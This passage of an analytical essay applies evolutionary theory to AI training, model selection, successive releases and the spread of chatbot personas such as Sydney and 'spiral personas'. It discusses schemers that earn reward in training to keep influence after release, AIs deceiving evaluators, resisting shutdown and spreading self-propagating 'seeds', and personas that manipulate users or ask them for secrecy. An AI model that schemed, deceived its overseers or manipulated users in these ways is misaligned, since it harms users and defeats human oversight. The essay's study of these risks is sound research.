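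In the herd, the second quantity is the variation in speed among the deer. If they were all equally fast, selection could not change the herd. In the toy example there is only one network, so the second quantity is the step size an engineer chose. Frank accepts both readings. Because the formula can describe either the average of a population or a single set of parameters, it cannot show that a training run contains a population.

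Grimmer (2026) proves in *Direct From Darwin* that gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of an evolving asexual population if programmers add the right random noise. The simulation follows one small branch of a large population. Selection moves the branch's average up the fitness slope, and the noise represents genetic drift. The variance of the noise must very nearly equal the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus any increase in the variance within the branch. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, also needs a change to how it carries momentum from one step to the next.

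Grimmer's result could help biologists study evolution with tools from machine learning. But an ordinary training run lacks this specially calculated noise. Even a run with it would store one set of weights, and the rest of the population would exist only in the mathematics.

### The roles within one run

Nothing plays the replicator role in a single training run. Selection requires some parents to have more offspring than others, and each set of weights has exactly one successor. We could call that successor its offspring, since the two are similar and the first helped cause the second, but the weights would still be changing more like one deer growing up than like a herd evolving.

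Rewarded actions are a better candidate. If a model happens to write an unusual program that earns a high reward, training makes that program more probable, including its odd details. The program changes the weights and may then be written again, much as a young bird may hear a song, remember it and later sing it. However, two programs by the same model are alike mostly because the same weights produced both, just as a mother's thumb and her child's are alike because of shared genes. The earlier program accounts only for the extra resemblance that came from rewarding it.

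The model interacts with its tasks as a single unit, like a deer running from a wolf, because the reward depends on the finished program and not on any one weight. But an interactor in Hull's full sense must also affect what gets copied. A single training run copies nothing, so the model does not meet this requirement.

A trained model can still have abilities that look like engineering adaptations. They build up through many small changes that each tend to improve the score, and the untrained network had nothing like them. Whether the model owns adaptations depends on whether adjustment by reward or error counts as selection, and by Hull's definition it does not. Nothing fills the beneficiary role either, at least by Dawkins's standard, because nothing lasts through the training run as copies.

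### Patterns that gain influence

A looser sense of "selected" does apply within a training run. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, applies it to "cognitive patterns", which are computations within an AI that influence its actions. A pattern is selected in this sense when it gains influence over what the AI does. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for trash when trash is in view. If reaching for trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuits that led to that action, and the pattern gains influence.

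The essay suggests, only as an illustration, that researchers could measure a pattern's influence by disabling it, for example by setting some weights to zero, and recording how much the AI's action probabilities change. A pattern is highly influential if disabling it changes these probabilities a lot in many situations.

To predict which patterns will gain influence, the essay traces the effects of the actions they produce. Suppose a coding model earns one point for each test its program passes, and one of the ten tests is wrong, so that only a faulty program can pass them all. Three quite different motivations would lead a capable model to write the faulty program:

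- A reward-seeker wants the ten points.
- A schemer wants something that lies beyond training, such as a world with more paperclips. It collects the points so that it will still have influence once people are using the model.
- A "kludge" is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as a drive to pass whatever tests are present, that together happen to earn the full reward.

All three score ten, so they are equally fit, and the reward does not favor one over another. Similarly, two alleles that darkened a moth's wings with different pigments would be equally fit, because a bird responds only to the color. A model that tried to do what its developers wanted would write a correct program and score nine, so the flawed test selects against the motivation they intended.

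The difference between the three could matter after release. A schemer that no longer needed to earn points might try to gain power, while a kludge might keep writing code much as before. Good behavior in training is therefore weak evidence about motives if several motives would have produced it.

A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits, which favors reward-seekers and schemers. Schemers may also be more likely because many possible long-term goals would make an AI scheme. But habits are quicker to apply than reasoning about distant goals. Pretraining also matters, because a model may never try a high-reward trick during reinforcement learning, in which case training cannot reinforce it.

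Testing models before release adds another stage of selection. For example, developers might credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, and the developers could then retrain it. A schemer would have reason to refuse, because it could lose its influence by accepting. Motivations that were equally fit in training would then differ in overall fitness, and careless testing could favor the schemer.

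The essay's model leaves out a good deal, including how early accidents may shape a training run. For instance, a model that gets caught using a crude trick may never discover a subtle version that would have been rewarded. The essay treats motivations as a way to predict behavior, without claiming that the network has a separate part for each one.

A cognitive pattern resembles an allele in that its success depends on the success of the whole it belongs to. But an allele succeeds by becoming more numerous, while a pattern succeeds by having more influence on a single model's decisions. The essay's claim that training selects patterns is therefore compatible with the conclusion that a training run has no replicators.

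### When runs compete

Copying begins when developers run a search over several models. Suppose four runs produce models that solve 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of a set of tasks, for an average of 55. Further training raises each score by five points, which brings the average to 60. The developer then overwrites the worst model's weights with a copy of the best model's. The scores are now 75, 55, 65 and 75, and the average is 67.5. Training raised the average by 5 points and selection raised it by 7.5. If the developer had replaced all four with copies of the best, later rounds of selection would have no differences to select among until the models diverged again.

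In this process the weights are replicators, because their structure is copied almost perfectly from one file to another. Each model is an interactor, because its score determines whether its weights get copied. By Dawkins's criterion, the lasting beneficiary is whatever survives in the winning line of weights. The models are not reproducers in Griesemer's sense, because a copy contains no material from the original.

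It is less clear whether anything fills the role of owner. After one round of copying, high scores are more common because the developer selected for them, just as selection made dark wings more common among moths. High scores are therefore an adaptation only in the selection-product sense. Gradient descent within each run produced the abilities behind the scores, so nothing fills the role if we require an engineering adaptation built by selection among runs. Something could fill it after many rounds if the developer also varied the models' designs and improvements accumulated because better designs were selected.

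Eicher (2026) explored what such copying might preserve in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs and takes an alignment test, which scores how well it appears to do what people want. Each belief has a true value, which can be harmful, and a separate effect on the model's score. Models with higher scores are more likely to supply the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but improves the score.

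When test effects and true values were unrelated, the share of beliefs that were deceptive rose from an expected 25 percent at the start to about 35 percent at the end. When the two matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. The simulation copies whole models, so a harmful belief can spread because it belongs to a model that scores well, even if the belief contributes little to the score.

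In a second version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplied 10 percent of the beliefs, about 32 percent were deceptive at the end. The growth was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 10 percent includes only beliefs from the deceptive group, while the 32 percent includes any harmful belief that helps on the test, some of which can come from the neutral group. In the most elaborate version, deception fell substantially only when better evaluators, changing tests and mutation were combined. These results concern invented beliefs, not real networks, but they illustrate how selection on whole models can spread a trait that nobody wanted.

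### One release after another

A developer may start a new model from random weights rather than its predecessor's, and reuse the code, the data and what the staff have learned. In that case, these materials and methods are the replicators. The earlier model is not copied, although some of its traits may recur. If they recur in competing versions that something actively maintains, the model could count as a reconstitutor, like the squid and its bacteria. A persona, a character that a model presents, might also recur in this way.

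The released model is the interactor. Users, customers and regulators respond to it, and their response affects which methods developers keep. The model may own an engineering adaptation if a useful feature builds up over several releases because earlier versions of that feature succeeded. A feature that engineers designed in one step is different, because they produced it by foresight and selection at most preserved it.

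| Question | One run | Competing runs | Successive releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied? | Nothing | Weights | Code, data and methods, and sometimes weights |
| What is the interactor? | None in Hull's full sense, though the model meets its tasks as a whole | Each model in the search | Each released model |
| What owns the adaptation? | The model, but only if adjustment by reward or error counts as selection | The model, if improvements accumulate over many rounds | The model, for features that selection built up |
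| What benefits in the long run, by Dawkins's standard? | Nothing | The winning line of weights | The methods and data that keep being reused |
| Which role is empty? | Replicator, and with it interactor and beneficiary | Owner of an engineering adaptation, after a single round | Replicator at the level of the whole model, when weights start afresh |

### Would selection make AIs selfish?

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and favor selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine?*. Hendrycks starts by arguing that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions: there are many of them, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects it to produce selfish AIs. Competition would speed this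 up, because companies and governments would hand decisions to the most effective agents, which "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that those conditions do not determine what selection favors. Dog breeding also meets them, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves from a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding to a narrow one in which nobody does the selecting, and that only the narrow one supports his prediction.

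On one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard current AI is domesticated, because developers decide which systems to build, copy and release. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

AI development differs from typical Darwinian evolution in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can make large changes in one step and can predict some of the effects. Boudry and Friederich place such cases toward the margin of what Godfrey-Smith counts as Darwinian.

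Calling replicators selfish does not support Hendrycks's prediction. We can describe cocker spaniels' genes as tricking people into copying them by producing floppy ears, but that does not make the dogs selfish. Similarly, a set of weights might spread because users like a helpful model. Treating the weights' success as evidence that the model is selfish would confuse the beneficiary with the interactor.

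Hendrycks's point about competition is harder to dismiss, because rivalry can push companies toward results that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition. Airlines had reason to care about safety, since passengers avoid dangerous airlines and accidents are expensive. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses and is harder to understand, but they see no reason why either difference should favor selfishness. Their examples show only that competition can reward safety, which leaves open whether it will do so for AI.

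Boudry and Friederich's reply is weakest on deception. An AI that understood how people select it could hide its selfishness and pass their tests. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes what it should explain. But the selfishness need not come from selection among AIs. If the behavioral selection model is right, a schemer could arise within a single training run, and developers who select for docile behavior might then keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a catastrophe would be Darwinian only if selfishness built up gradually over generations. That answers Hendrycks's claim about natural selection, but it gives developers little reassurance.

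The two sides agree that if AIs "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, and if they vary and compete for computing power, selection could favor those that resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that very capable AIs might plan their own development, in which case selection would again not be blind.

### AIs that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich wrote that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 on its own, because people controlled which systems came next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, says that AIs play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation, but gives no figures.

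Harris models the case in which AIs do all the designing. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and people decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, which is the program's fitness. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and approximately reversible, but an AI could design a successor very unlike itself. Harris therefore arranges the possible programs as a tree in which descent never returns to an earlier program.

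Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program can produce only one successor, and every successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall toward zero. A program's immediate fitness can also be a poor guide to its long-run growth. Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Q has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, P has three descendants and Q has one. After three generations, P still has three, but Q has four, and its lead keeps growing. Harris measures this long-run growth per generation with a "lineage exponent".

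He then adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which from then on produces only copies of itself, so a good design can no longer disappear just because its successors are worse. If fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any program can reach.

In Hull's terms, locking supplies replicators. Without it, a program's descendants may not resemble it in ways that matter for fitness, and selection may have nothing to accumulate. Locking is sufficient but not necessary for fitness to approach its maximum, since Harris also gives an example in which fitness does so without locked copies. This fits Godfrey-Smith's view that selection can work without replicators, though some reliable inheritance still helps.

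High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right traits. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is its real capability plus its success at deceiving human evaluators, and programs pass on the two independently. With locking and limited fitness, both rise to their maximum. If capability can add up to 10 points and deception up to 2, the population's fitness approaches 12. Deception increases even though people control which programs get resources, so domestication does not prevent it when the breeders reward it by mistake.

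Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tasks instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tasks, as in the example of the faulty test, but they would gain nothing from deceiving an evaluator. He also shows that high average fitness may not be enough if one bad program could cause a catastrophe, because the harm from even a tiny share of such programs could outweigh the benefits of all the others.

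Harris's model leaves out communication among AIs and any attempt by them to adjust their designs to how people behave. It also leaves out the borrowing that Boudry and Friederich emphasize, because every program in its tree has only one parent, and an AI that combined its own code with a rival's would have two.

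## What plays each role when an AI persona spreads?

A persona can spread from one company's model to another's through text, without anyone copying weights. People post what a chatbot wrote, and developers train later models on those posts.

### Picking a character

Many of the documents a language model learns to predict in pretraining have people in them. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the characters a model learns to imitate in this way "personas". Personas include real people, fictional characters and earlier AI systems. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally talk to. The Assistant has beliefs and goals at least in the sense that a character in a novel has them.

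"Selection" here means picking a character from this repertoire. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models went on to generate text expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by considering what sort of character would write such code. Suppose a model in effect assigns a 90 percent probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 10 percent to its being a malicious one. If a conscientious programmer would write a given insecure program 1 percent of the time and a malicious one 50 percent of the time, then a single example raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 10 percent to 0.05/0.059, or about 85 percent.

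The share of fast deer in the herd grew by the same arithmetic, with numbers of offspring in place of these probabilities. But the malicious programmer has no offspring, and the model does not contain a population of programmers. Marks and colleagues also think it somewhat too strong to say that later training only shifts such probabilities. Even if it did, it would select a persona in the sense that a director selects an actor for a part.

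### How Sydney got into later models

Differential reproduction could still occur between one model and the next, because only characters that people quote or write about leave text for later models to learn from. Suppose a chatbot writes something striking in the voice of some character. Users quote it and journalists write about it, and their text ends up in the training data of later models. Those models can imitate the character more easily, and users who have read about it ask for it.

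Some evidence supports the first half of this loop. Marks and colleagues report that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current ones. Fiction seems to have a similar effect. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued the text by giving the goal as making paperclips. That is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and the model's later training is unlikely to have rewarded it.

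The best-known AI persona to have spread is Sydney, which appeared by accident in Microsoft's Bing Search in early 2023 and became famous for its odd relationship with people. Microsoft changed the product within weeks, but by then Sydney's writings had spread across blogs, social networks and newspapers. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models write 4,536 children's fables with either no instructions about who they were, Bing's original instructions, which had leaked, or only the line "You are Sydney." That line gives a model almost no information unless it has already learned who Sydney is.

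The original Sydney tended to repeat nearly identical phrases, probably because Microsoft had chosen a poor method for picking each next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't have that problem, but it wrote the same way when told it was Sydney. We would expect a copied quirk to persist like this without its original cause. However, Milička and Bednářová offer this only as an example and had not yet compared how often each persona does it. They also warn that the later Sydney may differ from the original, because models learned from what people wrote about Sydney as well as from the transcripts.

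### Spiral personas

Sydney is one character, but Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described a family of them. Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand to find out what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to have become psychotic. Most of the users turned out not to be psychotic, but the cases all involved a persona that claimed to have awakened and wrote at length about consciousness, recursion and, above all, spirals. Lopez called these "spiral personas".

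In a typical case, a ChatGPT user reported in April 2025 that an entity had emerged in their chats. By May the user and the persona were posting as a pair, or "dyad", and the account had little about the user's earlier interests. The pair then began a project. Some pairs wrote and tested "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Some made "spores", which describe one particular persona in enough detail for another chat to resume it. Others started forums, campaigned for AI rights or published manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting into the training data of later models. Lopez calls the project stage very consistent, but CivAI's *Parasitic AI* puts it at about 30 percent of cases.

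Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April, days after OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The vast majority began with that model. Users often carried their personas to other companies' models. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half of the attempts worked.

This evidence is useful, but the sample is biased because Lopez could see only people who posted. It would miss a persona that kept its user quiet, so the personas' apparent tendency to spread is partly a result of where Lopez looked. Few transcripts were available, so it is hard to tell how much the users had asked for. Lopez's own judgment, based largely on public posts, was that most of these relationships were harmful.

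One commenter objected to calling the personas parasites. People who believe a sentient being is in trouble have an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, and the commenter compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity that never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a host's good motives do not settle whether something is a parasite. That seems right, but it does not address the commenter's further point that a seed spreads because somebody believes something about it. To predict which seeds will spread, we need to know what people find convincing.

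### The persona as a symptom

*Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay that builds on Lopez's work, argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is a symptom of it. The persona is the natural candidate for the replicator because it seems to reproduce whenever it starts up in a new chat, but the essay rejects it by comparing it with the user. Someone who spends all day posting about spirals is a host, and nobody would say that this person is what multiplies. The essay treats the persona in the model the same way.

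If so, a persona's aims can differ from whatever makes the pattern successful. Suppose one seed produces a gentle persona that wants only friendship and suggests that the user tell others about it. Another produces a persona that wants power but swears its user to secrecy. Each starts with 100 users. In each round, every 100 users of the first seed are replaced by 120 new ones, and every 100 users of the second by 80. After ten rounds the first seed has 619 users and the second has 11. The gentle persona may be sincere, but its seed spread because users told others. The essay makes the same point about distress, since personas that seem to suffer, or do suffer, might spread better because of it.

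The reasoning is sound. Similarly, floppy ears can help a spaniel's genes spread without making the spaniel selfish. Still, we can learn a little from a persona's aims. One that wants to spread will probably ask its user for help, and one that cares about its user may keep that user well enough to go on posting. Calling the persona a "symptom" also understates its part in the spread, because a symptom can help transmit a disease, as coughing does with a cold.

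Lopez had taken the persona to be the agent and the model to be the material it runs on. Lopez was asking which entity acts, while the essay addresses what gets copied. These are mostly different questions, so the two accounts disagree less than they appear to.

The essay bases its predictions on the rule that how a parasite travels affects how much it can harm its host and still spread. Mosquitoes carry the myxoma virus between rabbits, for example, and they do not bite dead ones. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship requires its user to keep functioning. One that spreads through public posts requires the user only long enough to post, and one that spreads through training data requires only the upload. If AIs passed a pattern directly to one another, its spread would not depend on the condition of any human. The essay therefore predicts that separate strains will develop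 for separate routes, and that they will be more harmful where the user matters less.

### Four answers for each route

None of these sources puts all four of Hull's and Lloyd's questions to personas, so the answers here are the author's own analysis. They depend on how the persona got into the chat:

| Question | A user pastes a seed or spore | The model learned the character in training | The persona arises afresh |
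|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied? | The text of the seed or spore | Transcripts and articles about the character | Nothing |
| What is the interactor? | The user and the persona as a pair | The persona, in chats that people go on to quote | None in Hull's full sense |
| What owns the adaptation? | The persona, if traits that help it spread build up over many rounds | The persona, on the same condition | Nothing |
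| What benefits in the long run, by Dawkins's standard? | The wording that people keep copying | The wording that keeps returning to the training data | Nothing |

The persona and user together are the best candidate for the interactor in the first column, because a seed spreads only if the persona writes something that moves the user and the user then posts it. They resemble the squid and its bacteria in this respect. Someone who prefers Godfrey-Smith's approach could treat the user as part of the persona's environment and would still expect the same seeds to spread.

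The owner of adaptations is the hardest role to fill. Spiral personas have traits that look made for spreading, such as their talk of continuity and of a duty to awaken others. These traits are adaptations, even in the weaker sense, only if they became common because they helped the personas spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question using ideas that spread among AI agents. They had a language model write and revise texts that carried an idea from one agent to another, and kept the versions that did this best. The selected texts often dwelt on consciousness, persistence and resonance, much as spiral personas do.

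They then had the model write new texts without any selection. Consciousness or persistence came up in 96 percent of the new texts and 99 percent of the selected ones, and resonance in 29 and 22 percent respectively. Selection therefore did little to make these themes common. The model already associated them with the spread of ideas. The themes do seem to help somewhat, because texts without them generally spread less well, but that may be a fortuitous benefit, like the flying fish's weight.

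The seed is a better candidate for beneficiary than the persona, because a popular seed can outlast thousands of chats, while a persona usually ends with its chat unless someone saves it. Users may gain or lose in the everyday sense, and Lopez found cases of both, some of them extreme.

### Copied or rebuilt?

A seed is a replicator on either Hull's or Godfrey-Smith's definition. People can paste it letter for letter, and if somebody edits it, the edit shows up in later copies. But a model has to build the persona each time from the seed and whatever its weights supply, so the same seed may produce rather different characters in different models.

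Godfrey-Smith's test for a replicator can separate two cases. Suppose a persona picks up a new catchphrase and then writes a spore that includes it. If a second model reads the spore and uses the phrase, a change in the first persona has caused a change in the next through a text file. Birdsong passes between birds in much the same way, through sound. Now suppose two strangers' chats both turn to spirals because GPT-4o tends toward them. A change in one persona would not change the other. The personas are alike because they share a cause, as a mother's thumb and her child's do.

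Lopez's evidence suggests that the second case was more common. Some users were upset to find insights they had reached with their AI on other people's pages, and assumed that someone had leaked or stolen them. More likely, one model kept producing the same ideas. Such personas are reconstituted rather than copied. They count as reconstitutors in the strict sense only if they come in competing variants. If GPT-4o's weights kept producing a single variant, the persona would be more like the sunlight that reaches every generation of squid.

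Literal copying makes a large difference to what survives. In some experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents. When agents retold an idea in their own words, it often drifted toward something the next agent could accept more easily. One message about AI rights ended up as little more than a promise to treat the next mind as real. The chain carried on just as well without the original idea, so in Hull's terms what persisted was a lineage. Ideas lasted better when agents copied the text word for word. Agents that get their character from a few small text files are closer to plain copying than spiral personas are, because a copy of the files is nearly all it takes to start the same agent elsewhere. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) also distinguishes these agents from spiral personas because they could spread without human help.

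### Do spiral personas evolve?

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* denied that these personas evolve by natural selection, arguing that gradient descent produced their behavior and that copies of a model's weights contain no errors for selection to act on. This is a good objection to treating the weights as what evolves, but it does not apply to seeds, which people both copy and edit.

The essay acknowledges a different weakness in seeds. Anyone can combine pieces of several texts, so a strain may not hold together as a biological lineage does. Selection can still occur, because Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents. But to show that it has occurred, researchers would have to record which versions of a seed gave rise to which others, and how many users each version gained. Lopez's survey was not designed to do this. The argument over the myxoma virus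 stalled for lack of similar data.

Another commenter argued instead that GPT-4o had learned during training that vaguely spiritual talk pleased certain users, and so it steered conversations that way. The commenter thought the seeds and spores made the chats more interesting but did not drive the behavior. Their main evidence was that new cases seemed to stop appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

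OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and brought it back within days after users protested. Their attachment to a persona thus helped keep a whole model in service for another six months, although that is persistence and not reproduction. OpenAI withdrew the model for good on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which could mean about 100,000 people. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026).

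Spiral personas should have carried on in other models if they had spread mainly as text, but faded along with GPT-4o if it was rebuilding them. Lopez saw a noticeable decline in August 2025, which fits the second explanation, as does the commenter's impression. Neither observation is a count, and GPT-4o returned so quickly that month that its absence cannot be the whole reason for the decline. Some personas did move to other models, so text must have carried part of the pattern, but the decline suggests that most new cases depended on GPT-4o's tendencies. This is weak evidence against the essay, which mentions that lineages might often die out when companies replace their models. We therefore need a test that could show the essay is wrong.

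### The test for late 2026

The essay proposes such a test, predicting that distinct strains would appear within about a year, some suited to long relationships, some suited to fast public spread, and some aimed at people with no interest in mysticism. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, with the same dynamics, imagery and kind of user, that would be evidence against strong selection.

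The evidence so far points weakly to uniformity. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reported in August that the belief was gaining followers, but the figure given is Lopez's count of about 10,000 cases in 2025, and the themes are still AI consciousness and rights. In September, Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, retold a report from *The Verge* with the same Spiral, concern for AI rights and duty to spread the word. Many of the accounts it describes got little or no response. Both articles draw on Lopez's research, so they may only be describing the old cases again. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined new material from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread self-propagating ideas of this kind but no evidence of great success.

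The essay also predicted that the imagery would change faster than the habits that help a persona spread, because a spiral seems more arbitrary than a request to share a seed. But the spirals persist in these accounts, as we would expect if models tend to produce such imagery even without selection.

Personas that combined several routes would also be evidence against the essay, and the evidence on this point is more direct, though older. The pairs that Lopez described in 2025 kept up long relationships, and many of them also posted seeds, ran forums or wrote for future training data. The essay predicts that specialists will emerge over time, so early personas that combined routes do not refute it. With so few cases after the decline, there may not have been enough rounds of copying for specialists to appear. The essay also mentions this possibility, but notes that parasitology would then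 be of little use for predicting what personas do next.
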